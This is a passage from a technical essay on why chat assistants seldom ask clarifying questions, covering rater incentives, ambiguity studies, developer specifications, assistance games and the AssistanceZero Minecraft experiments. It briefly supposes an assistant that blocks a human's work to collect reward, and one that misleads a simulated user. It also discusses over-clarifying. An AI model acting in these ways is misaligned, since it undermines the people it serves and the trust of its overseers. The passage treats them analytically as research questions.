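Automatic checkers score clarifying questions lower than these raters do. A program that compares a final answer with a reference gives a clarifying question zero, because the question contains no final answer. A guess that is right one time in five earns 0.2 on average. Asking can therefore only lower a model's score unless the training setup includes someone to reply.

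In standard preference labelling, raters see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the assistant's next turn, but they don't see what a clarifying question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters therefore favour a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that leaves the task unfinished. They acknowledge that this is speculation. The preference labels in their own experiments come from simulated users, so the experiments don't measure how human raters treat questions.

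Their remedy, described in a later section, is to let the simulated users reply and then judge each response by whether those users end up with the right answer. In the Portland case, asking would satisfy every user and guessing only 80 percent, so asking would be rated higher. But asking would also be rated higher for the forecast, because the extra turn counts against a question only to break a tie. Labels made by looking one turn ahead reflect whether a reply leads users to the right answer, but not how bad a wrong guess would be.

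### Do models notice the ambiguity?

A model might also fail to ask because it doesn't notice that a request has several readings. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset built from real Google searches. Of these, 425 are labeled as having one meaning and 575 as having several. AmbigQA also contains about 4.3 rewrites of each ambiguous question, each spelling out one meaning. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

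Ten models answered the questions. In a separate run, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then marked which answers from the first run contained a clarifying question. The table gives the results for models working without retrieved documents. The second and third columns show how often a model called a question ambiguous, and the last two show how often it asked for clarification.

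| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
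| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models correctly identified more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification in more than about 5 percent of its responses. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it.

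The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Most of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its judgments hardly distinguished the two groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, but its rates for the two groups differed by only 24 percentage points. GPT-4.1 also called 52 percent of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although each rewrite was meant to have a single meaning. The prompt may have contributed by listing several ways a question can be ambiguous, thereby encouraging the model to look for them.

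The low rates of asking also need careful interpretation. The prompt in the first run told the models to answer the question directly, so asking for clarification would have gone against their instructions. GPT-5-nano had no category for an answer that states its assumption or covers several readings, so naming the lead actress in each of the three *Annie* films would have counted as a plain answer.

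GPT-5-nano was also inconsistent. It marked 99.5 percent of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3 percent as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals. By the definitions in its prompt, at least 99 percent should have counted as answers and nothing else, but it put only 91.7 percent in that category. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, and so does Claude 3.5 Haiku's apparent tendency to ask more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

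Asking would not always have helped. GPT-4.1 answered only 55 percent of the rewritten questions correctly, even though they include the information a user's reply would have supplied. A reply is worth less to an assistant that can't make good use of it. Wrong answers to trivia questions like these also usually do little harm, so an assistance-game agent might have answered many of them without asking too.

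Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages attached to each question. On average, accuracy rose from 54 to 67 percent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 percent on ambiguous ones. But GPT-4o identified only 62 percent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked about only 0.3 percent of them, down from 2.3 percent. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat relevant text as a sign that the question is answerable, without checking whether the text supports several answers. If so, assistants that search the web before answering may ask even less often.

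These models are old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), three months before the paper appeared. It is slightly unclear which Claude versions the study used, because one supplementary table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 where the others list the 3.5 models. Either way, the study provides no direct evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026.

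OpenAI hasn't published comparable rates for its later models, but what it has published suggests that the issue remains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* gives developers a prompt to counter overconfident responses to ambiguous queries. The prompt instructs the model to point out the ambiguity and then either ask up to three precise questions or present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it advertised that the model delivers what users ask for "with less back and forth". That could mean the model interprets requests more accurately, or that it guesses more readily.

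### What happens in longer conversations

Bare trivia questions poorly represent how people use assistants. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines grounding in logs of actual conversations. Grounding is the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other, such as asking what someone meant or confirming a detail. The paper compares people's conversations with language models, from WildChat and Bing Chat, to conversations between people in MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. The language models were a third as likely as the humans to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Early grounding problems also predicted later breakdowns in a conversation.

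However, the people and the chatbots in this comparison were doing different tasks. A person taking a hotel booking has to ask for the dates, while someone asking a chatbot for a poem may be happy with any poem. Some of the gap will therefore come from the tasks.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared how models performed when they received the same instructions all at once or in pieces over several turns. The researchers split up complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving mathematics problems. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models.

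Performance dropped by 39 percent on average when models received a task in pieces over several messages. Models that received all the pieces in one message did nearly as well as with the original wording, so splitting up the text was not the main problem. Over several messages, the models' best results fell only moderately, but the spread between their good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to models that attempt a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those assumptions after the user has supplied the missing facts.

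The experiment shows that an early guess can do harm beyond the turn in which the model makes it. It doesn't show that a clarifying question would have recovered the whole loss. A model could also have done better by waiting, or by discarding its first attempt when new information arrived. Real users may also volunteer more than the simulator did, especially when they see a response going wrong.

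### What is known about the cause

The studies all found that chat models up to 2025 seldom asked for clarification. They don't establish why, and the argument about raters is only one possible explanation.

Su and Cardie blame training that rewards whatever annotators find helpful. They suggest that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity when showing it isn't rewarded. But they tested only finished models, so their results are equally consistent with a model that never learned to ask. Zhang and colleagues also started from this argument about annotators and built a training method around it. If better labels improved a model's behavior, that would show that labels can teach a model to ask, but not that poor labels originally caused the problem.

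In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had language models write the next turn in human conversations involving emotional support, teaching and persuasion. The models' turns were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the human turns at the same points to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement of what the other person had said. The study also found that training on the preference data then in use reduced these behaviours.

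That is evidence that preference training can make models less likely to ask questions, but it doesn't show which feature of the data was responsible. Raters may have disliked questions because they couldn't see the next turn, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. Or the data may have contained few good questions for raters to prefer, in which case showing them the full conversation would have made little difference.

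Other parts of the pipeline could also discourage questions. For example, InstructGPT's supervised examples left out very unclear prompts. Developers also write instructions that favour answering, and a model that follows them will seldom ask, whether or not its raters liked questions.

Researchers could test the rater argument directly by having people compare answers and clarifying questions for the same requests, while varying how serious a wrong guess would be. Half the raters would see only the next turn, and half would see the whole conversation. Researchers could then train otherwise identical models on the two sets of labels. If the argument is right, the model trained on next-turn labels should ask less often than the other, and how often it asks should hardly depend on how serious a wrong guess would be.

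### What developers say they want

Developers' written rules take the stakes of guessing into account. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), under uncertainty and clarifying questions, OpenAI wants the assistant to weigh the damage a wrong assumption could do against the bother of a question. This resembles an informal value-of-information calculation. The assistant should first try to fill the gap from context or from trusted sources such as files and the web, and ask only if it is still unsure.

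The edition is not the newest. The company's release notes list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither summary mentions a change to this rule, but both updates included smaller edits that the notes don't describe.

In one of the examples, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. OpenAI wants the assistant to list colleges in Rochester, New York, and add that the user can say if they meant a different Rochester. It counts the reply "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" as a violation. This matches the conclusion about the Portland forecast, where one reading is much more likely and a mistake does little harm.

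In other examples, whether the assistant should ask depends on the context. If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the assistant should ask whether they mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the football team in New York or the baseball team in Japan, or give an answer that covers all three. If its memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco team, it should answer without asking. In assistance-game terms, the memory makes one goal much more likely, which reduces the value of asking. If a user wants a Valentine's Day card for their husband, the assistant should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would hardly help. If a developer wants code translated and only code returned, the assistant should pick a plausible runtime environment and note it in a comment, because there may be no person to answer a question.

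OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and therefore to avoid trivial questions. This assumption works like a prior over goals, but it is stated in words, without probabilities. OpenAI asks for more caution from agents that act in the world, which should minimise the expected harm from irreversible mistakes and get confirmation for steps that go beyond what the request clearly implies.

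Anthropic similarly asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. The constitution says that stopping to wait for a person during long autonomous tasks can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question and continuing with other work in the meantime, or making choices that people can see and reverse. Pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay when Claude is about to take a destructive action.

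For ordinary chat, Anthropic's published instructions favour answering more strongly. In its own apps, Anthropic used the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) to tell Claude Opus 4.5 to do its best with a query, even an ambiguous one, before asking for clarification. The model was also told to avoid asking more than one question per response.

These documents set out aims that models can fail to meet, and OpenAI lists several reasons why. Training may lag behind the text, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with the text. A model may also produce the right responses in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The Portland ratings would be an example of training that conflicts with the text. Under the written rule, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a mistake,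 but those raters' pairwise comparisons contain no information about those consequences. A developer would have to supply that information some other way, for instance by training a judge model to apply the rule.

### The case for answering first

Every user who is asked a question has to answer it, whereas a wrong guess affects only the users whom the assistant misread. This is why answering immediately was better for the Portland forecast. The argument is stronger when the other reading is rarer and the mistake is milder, and many requests to chat assistants resemble the forecast more than the flight.

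An assistant can also state its assumption, as in the Rochester example, so that a user who meant something else can correct it immediately. For the earlier user who wants three forecasts for the same city, asking at the start was worth 27, and guessing with an immediate correction was worth 27.8, assuming the correction took no effort. If correcting the assistant takes $k$ from the user, guessing is worth $27.8 - 0.2k$, because only one user in five has to do it. Guessing is therefore better when $k$ is below 4, even though answering a question takes only 3.

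This depends on the correction working. Suppose a corrected assistant switches to the right city with probability $\rho$ and otherwise keeps giving forecasts for the wrong one. Ignoring the effort of correcting it, guessing first is worth

$$0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times \big(-1 + 20\rho - 2(1-\rho)\big) = 23.4 + 4.4\rho$$

which exceeds 27 only if $\rho$ is above about 0.82. A forecast is easy to redo, and a current assistant would surely manage it nearly every time. A long program or report built on a wrong assumption is harder to repair, and this is where the results of Laban and colleagues count against guessing. Their models did badly because they held on to early assumptions after the user had supplied the facts. The claim that a stated assumption is cheap to correct is therefore partly a claim about how good the model is at changing course, and it has to be checked for each model and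 kind of task.

Assistants can also ask too much. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, give over-clarifying as an example of how a model trained for reward can fail users who want a concise answer. In Su and Cardie's data, GPT-4.1 judged about 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but also 220 of the 425 clear ones. If it had asked for clarification each time, a third of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary, and the proportion would be higher where a smaller share of requests is ambiguous. Making a model act on its judgments of ambiguity would therefore do little good until those judgments improve.

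Frequent questions can make people's answers less useful. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial steps may train them to approve everything automatically. In the off-switch game, a person who approves every action gives the robot no information about whether the action is good, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for her decision.

OpenAI suggests that an assistant ask a question and begin preliminary work at the same time where feasible, so it does not always have to choose between asking and answering. According to the company's release notes, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start of a long response, so the user can redirect it while it is still working. The user can then correct a misreading without first answering a question.

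For purchases and other steps that are hard to undo, stating an assumption helps only if the user sees it before the assistant acts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a complete business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything. Before booking, the assistant lists the dates, the area for the hotel, a budget limit of $4,000 and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. This one question covers all the assumptions, and if they are right, the user can answer it with a single word.

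## Computing a solution, from small grids to Minecraft

The Portland example had two goals and a few options, so a little arithmetic could find the best option. A useful assistant would have to compare options across a vast number of goals and many steps. Researchers have long doubted that a computer could do this. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, most had dismissed assistance games for complex settings, and researchers had solved only games with around ten possible goals or fewer.

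### Turning two players into one

The human's best policy depends on how the assistant will interpret the human's actions, and the right interpretation depends on the human's policy. For cooperative games in which each player knows something the other doesn't, general solution methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that CIRL is easier than this, because the only private information is the human's knowledge of $\theta$. They imagined a coordinator who chooses moves for both players without knowing $\theta$. This turns the game into a POMDP with one decision-maker, in which each hidden state combines a world state and a goal.

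Since the coordinator doesn't know the goal, it can't simply tell the human what to do. It has to give her an instruction for every goal she might have, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". One move by the coordinator is a full set of these instructions plus an action for the assistant, so the number of possible moves is

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$$

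With 5 human actions and 10 goals, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, sets of instructions for each assistant action. With 20 goals, there are about 95 trillion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem could still be very hard.

### Removing the exponential factor

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the coordinator doesn't need to consider all these sets of instructions. Their method works backwards from the last step, as POMDP solvers commonly do, and considers plans for the robot at each step. A plan specifies what the robot does now and which plan it will follow after each possible human action.

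Once the robot's plan is fixed, the human's best action is easy to find, because she knows her own goal. For a person who wants soup, the method checks each of her actions, looks up what the robot would do afterwards, and keeps the action that leads to the highest value. It then does the same for each other goal. With 5 actions and 10 goals, this takes 50 checks for each plan and world state, where the original reduction had 9,765,625 sets of instructions to consider. In symbols, the value of following plan $\sigma$ from state $s$, which here includes the goal, is

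$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

where $a^R$ is the robot's action under the plan and $v(a^H)$ is the plan it follows after seeing the human do $a^H$. Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut never discards the optimal policy, and that it cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

The original reduction also produced a policy that was optimal only if the human was perfectly rational. In the new formula, a designer can replace the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. This allows for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on each action's value.

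Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game in which both players earn 1 if they prepare the recipe the human wants and 0 otherwise. The table shows how long it took to find the best robot policy when the game had two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
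| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The faster method also made it possible to compute optimal play in a larger game. In one case the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat, which both need. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants the sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. With this kind of signalling, the optimal pair prepared the right meal every time, whereas up to half of the recipes went wrong when the human ignored the robot's need to learn.

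### What remains hard

Malik and colleagues removed the factor that came from the number of goals, but the number of plans still grows very quickly with their length. If each player has 5 actions, the robot has 5 one-step plans. A two-step plan needs a first action and a response to each of the 5 things the human might do, which gives $5 \times 5^5 = 15{,}625$ plans. There are about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ three-step plans. Solvers can discard most plans, but exact methods still fail quickly as games grow. For larger cooking games, including one with about $10^{10}$ states, Malik and colleagues used approximate methods, some of which sample possible futures instead of covering them all.

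Even a game that lasts a single step can be hard to solve. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a game in which the human acts once, the assistant responds once, and the two then play again, possibly with a new goal. With 10 goals and 5 actions per player, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Working out the human's best action separately for each goal leaves the assistant's $5^5 = 3{,}125$ policies to compare. But with 20 actions per player, the assistant would have $20^{20}$ policies, or about $10^{26}$.

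Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most specialists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case, so a particular game may be much easier. "Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in the number of goals, so the algorithms are little help when that number is astronomically large.

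Some games are easy to solve because of their structure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which the human's first informative action can reveal her goal completely, provided that both players reason about how the other will interpret it. The robot then has to plan under uncertainty for only one step, and a short calculation solves the whole game exactly. The paper demonstrates this with a choice between two block shapes.

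### A house the assistant can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft Building Assistance Game to have far more possible goals than earlier assistance games. A human and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. The human sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the human does.

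The goal $\theta$ is the complete grid of blocks, so there are over $10^{400}$ possible goals, most of them meaningless jumbles. The game draws its goals from a collection of houses people built in an earlier study, and regularities in those houses make it possible to guess the rest of a house from a few blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of the houses out of training and used them for testing.

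The reward is based on edit distance, $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of blocks anyone would have to place or break to turn the current grid into the goal. Each step earns

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

where $s'$ is the grid after both players have acted. A correct placement or removal earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but its text makes the intention clear.) An assistant that is right with probability $p$ expects $2p - 1$ from changing a block, so it should act only if it is more than 50 percent sure. It can help to dig the foundations with little idea of the final design, but it needs much more information to add decorations.

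Laidlaw and colleagues also simplified the problem by fixing the human model before training the assistant. Shah and colleagues had shown that this leaves an ordinary single-agent POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP. Solving it does not require the coordinator or its sets of instructions. However, the human follows a fixed rule, as in the models before CIRL, so training finds the best response to one assumed kind of person rather than the best pair of policies.

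### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the goal. When the goal was hidden, the assistant built 0 percent of the house and saved the human no work.

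Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy. It depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and a sensible guess about a block will sometimes lose a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. It also has to learn from this noisy reward both to predict the goal and to act on that prediction.

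The assistant did a little better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own actions and added a training term that encouraged it to choose the right type of block. The best PPO assistant then built about 7 percent of the house. But rewarding only the assistant's actions means the two players no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain reward by stopping the human from doing work that the assistant could do itself.

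### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. In chess, a program can work out exactly what position a move leads to. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a goal that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore has a network that reads the history $h$ of states and actions and produces four outputs, which the paper calls heads:

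- the policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the value head estimates the total future reward;
- the reward-parameter head gives a probability distribution over goals, which serves as the assistant's belief;
- the human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

No program could list a probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses. The reward-parameter head instead gives each of the 1,100 cells ten probabilities, one per block type, for a total of 11,000. This works well here because the reward for changing a block depends only on what belongs in that cell.

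Before each action in training, the program runs 100 simulations of what might happen next. Starting from the current history, each simulation repeatedly picks the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a) + c\, \pi(a \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of trying the action so far, $\pi$ is the policy head's probability for it, $N$ counts how often earlier simulations tried each action, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. The program then samples a human action from the human-action head, works out the new state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals:

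$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

where $h'$ is the history with the new actions added. When a simulation reaches a history that the search hasn't visited before, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages for all the steps that led there. The program favours the actions that the simulations chose most often.

Because the search simulates the human's actions and updates the belief after each one, it can find when waiting is better than acting. Suppose the assistant is 70 percent sure that a cell should hold stone and gives a 30 percent chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the human's next action will show which is right, the assistant can wait one step and place the stone only if it belongs there. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The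 same calculation applies to asking which Portland the user means, except that here the human was going to act anyway.

The network learns from these practice games by minimising a loss with five terms, averaged over time steps:

$$\lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda_2 (\hat{V} - G)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat{p}(\theta \mid h) + \lambda_4 D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{p} \,\|\, \hat{p}_{\text{old}}) - \lambda_5 \log \hat{p}(a^H \mid h)$$

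The first term moves the policy head towards the search's choices. The second moves the value estimate $\hat{V}$ towards $G$, the discounted reward that the players earned afterwards. The third trains the network to give high probability to the true house. The training program can compute this term because it chose the house, even though the assistant can't see the house while playing. The fifth trains the network to give high probability to the human's actual next action.

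The fourth term penalizes goal predictions that move too far from those the network made when it first played the game. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the network was overfitting to the houses it had seen most recently. In a smaller test, removing this term reduced the assistant's share of the house from about 25 to 18 percent. When they removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant contributed nothing useful.

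### Results with simulated and real people

The table gives averages from two comparisons on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training. The first used a human model that imitates real players. The second used one that combines imitation with planning, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose after comparing eight human models. "Human actions" means the number of blocks that the simulated human placed or broke.

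| Human model | Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| Imitation | PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Imitation and planning | Pretraining only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
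| Imitation and planning | SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well in the first comparison when the researchers turned off the search and used only the policy head. The search matters during training, but the finished assistant works without it. AssistanceZero also trained for about 8.2 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for PPO, and used more computation per step. But extra training alone doesn't explain its advantage, because the version without memory also failed.

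The last two baselines in the table imitate the first stages of the chat pipeline. For pretraining, Laidlaw and colleagues had a human model build houses in 10,000 simulated sessions, then trained a network to predict the model's actions without access to the goal. For SFT, they trained that network further to imitate an experienced player acting as the assistant. They had only nine recorded sessions for this step, so SFT might have done better with more examples. AssistanceZero's human model came from the same small set of recordings, 18 sessions in all, but the assistant could train with that model millions of times and be scored based on the true house.

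Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person had a different house and built it five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the SFT assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

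Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one session, it had built the walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped remove the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. If a person breaks one block in the top row, the rest of the row is probably wrong too, and an assistant with a good belief about the house can act on that.

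Because there were only 16 participants, the ratings are imprecise, with 90 percent margins of about 0.4 either way for AssistanceZero and 0.5 for the expert. The gap between AssistanceZero and SFT is well beyond margins of this size. One caption in the paper describes AssistanceZero as "nearly as helpful" as the expert, but the main text calls the remaining gap sizeable.

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an RLHF assistant, so their study doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. They left it out because raters would have had to compare single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements. Raters can't easily tell whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up without seeing what the assistant does next. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that SFT alone can come close to RLHF in language models, but applying that to Minecraft is an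 argument by analogy, which they didn't test.

The game also leaves out much of what makes conversation difficult. Every goal is a grid of blocks with an exact score, and the assistant learns only from actions. It can't ask what the roof should look like, but it can wait, or place a block and see whether the human breaks it. The results therefore show that an assistant can act well when it is unsure which of a huge number of goals the human has, but not that it can choose a good question.

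### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues end by sketching how to train a language model in the same way. The human's and the assistant's messages would be the actions, and the state would be the conversation so far. The goal $\theta$ would be a written task description, taken from a large collection and hidden from the assistant. Another language model would see the description and play the human, perhaps after further training on real chats. When the simulated human ended the conversation, a third model would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the description and the judge.

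As in any assistance game, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less by misleading people, because a judge who knows the task would still give a low score to an answer that fools the simulated user. This scoring would also give a programming assistant a reason to fix bugs the user hasn't noticed.

In the sketch, however, the judge checks only whether the assistant has completed the task. Designers would probably need to add a penalty for using the person's time, or the assistant would have little reason to limit its questions. The sketch also doesn't specify a training algorithm. AssistanceZero could break a house into 1,100 separate predictions, but a written task is harder to divide this way.

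Nobody appears to have published a training run that follows the whole sketch, although work from October 2026 comes close. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the assistant sees only an opening request, while a simulated user has more information, such as the full specification for a program or an author's notes for a piece of writing. In the mathematics tasks, the hidden information is the correct answer, so the assistant knows what the user wants but not the solution. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on whole conversations with a simulated user that stays fixed, like the human model in Minecraft. Its algorithm compares groups of conversations by their scores, much as Olmo 3's training compares groups of responses.

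*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment rather than infer their goal. Empowerment is roughly how much influence the person's own actions have over what happens next. The assistant learns to complete text up to the next point where the person has a decision to make, then leaves that decision to them. This method requires no list of possible goals, but it doesn't give the assistant an estimate of how much it would gain by asking which goal the person has in mind.

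## The model of the human

If the human model is wrong, an assistant can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still end up with the wrong belief.

Suppose two thirds of the users who ask about a Portland want the one in Oregon. People who want Oregon type the bare name 80 percent of the time. People who want Maine know theirs is the smaller city, so they type the bare name only 40 percent of the time and otherwise add the state. A bare "Portland" then raises the probability of Oregon from 67 to 80 percent, the starting figure in the earlier examples. At 80 percent, the assistant should give the forecast without asking.

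But if people who want Maine leave out the state as often as everyone else, the name alone is no evidence of which city they mean. The right probability is still 67 percent, below the 73 percent at which the assistant should stop asking, so it should ask. An assistant with the wrong model of the human would skip the question.

### People who act alone and people who teach

A common human model is the Boltzmann or noisily rational human, named after a formula in statistical physics. A person with goal $\theta$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

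$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a;\theta)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a';\theta)/\tau}}$$

Here $Q$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and acts as well as she can afterward. She makes more mistakes at a higher temperature $\tau$. If one action is worth 2 and the other 1, she picks the better one 98 percent of the time when $\tau$ is 0.25, 73 percent when it is 1, and 52 percent when it is 10. The fallible human in the off-switch game followed the same rule, with two options worth $U$ and 0.

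An assistant that gets the temperature wrong will infer too much or too little from what people do. Suppose a person has one of two possible goals, and each goal favors a different action by 1 point. If the true temperature is 1, seeing one of the actions should multiply the odds of the matching goal by 2.7. An assistant that assumes a temperature of 0.25 multiplies them by 55, so it treats an ordinary slip as strong evidence for the wrong goal.

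The Boltzmann human makes mistakes, but she still acts as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the error-free version of this behavior "demonstration by expert", and showed in a navigation task why it can be poor teaching. A simulated expert took the best route through a grid with two areas of high reward, and the robot watching learned where the highest reward was but little else. When the demonstrator went through both areas instead, the robot learned the rewards across the whole grid much more accurately. Similarly, someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible won't show a robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

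A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what they reveal about her goal, while a literal person simply pursues the goal. A literal assistant assumes that people are literal. A pragmatic assistant assumes that they are pedagogic, so it also considers why a person chose one action when a more revealing one was available.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a robot that doesn't know whether people may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is fine. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot reduces its probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third, while a pragmatic robot reduces it to zero because a pedagogic person would have taken the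 grass. If the person was just out for a walk, grass may well be allowed, but the pragmatic robot has ruled that out.

The same choice arises with language. A user who types "shorten this report" could have typed "summarise this report". A pragmatic assistant infers from the verb that she wants tighter sentences, which is a mistake if she never considered the other verb.

### A goal the person can't signal

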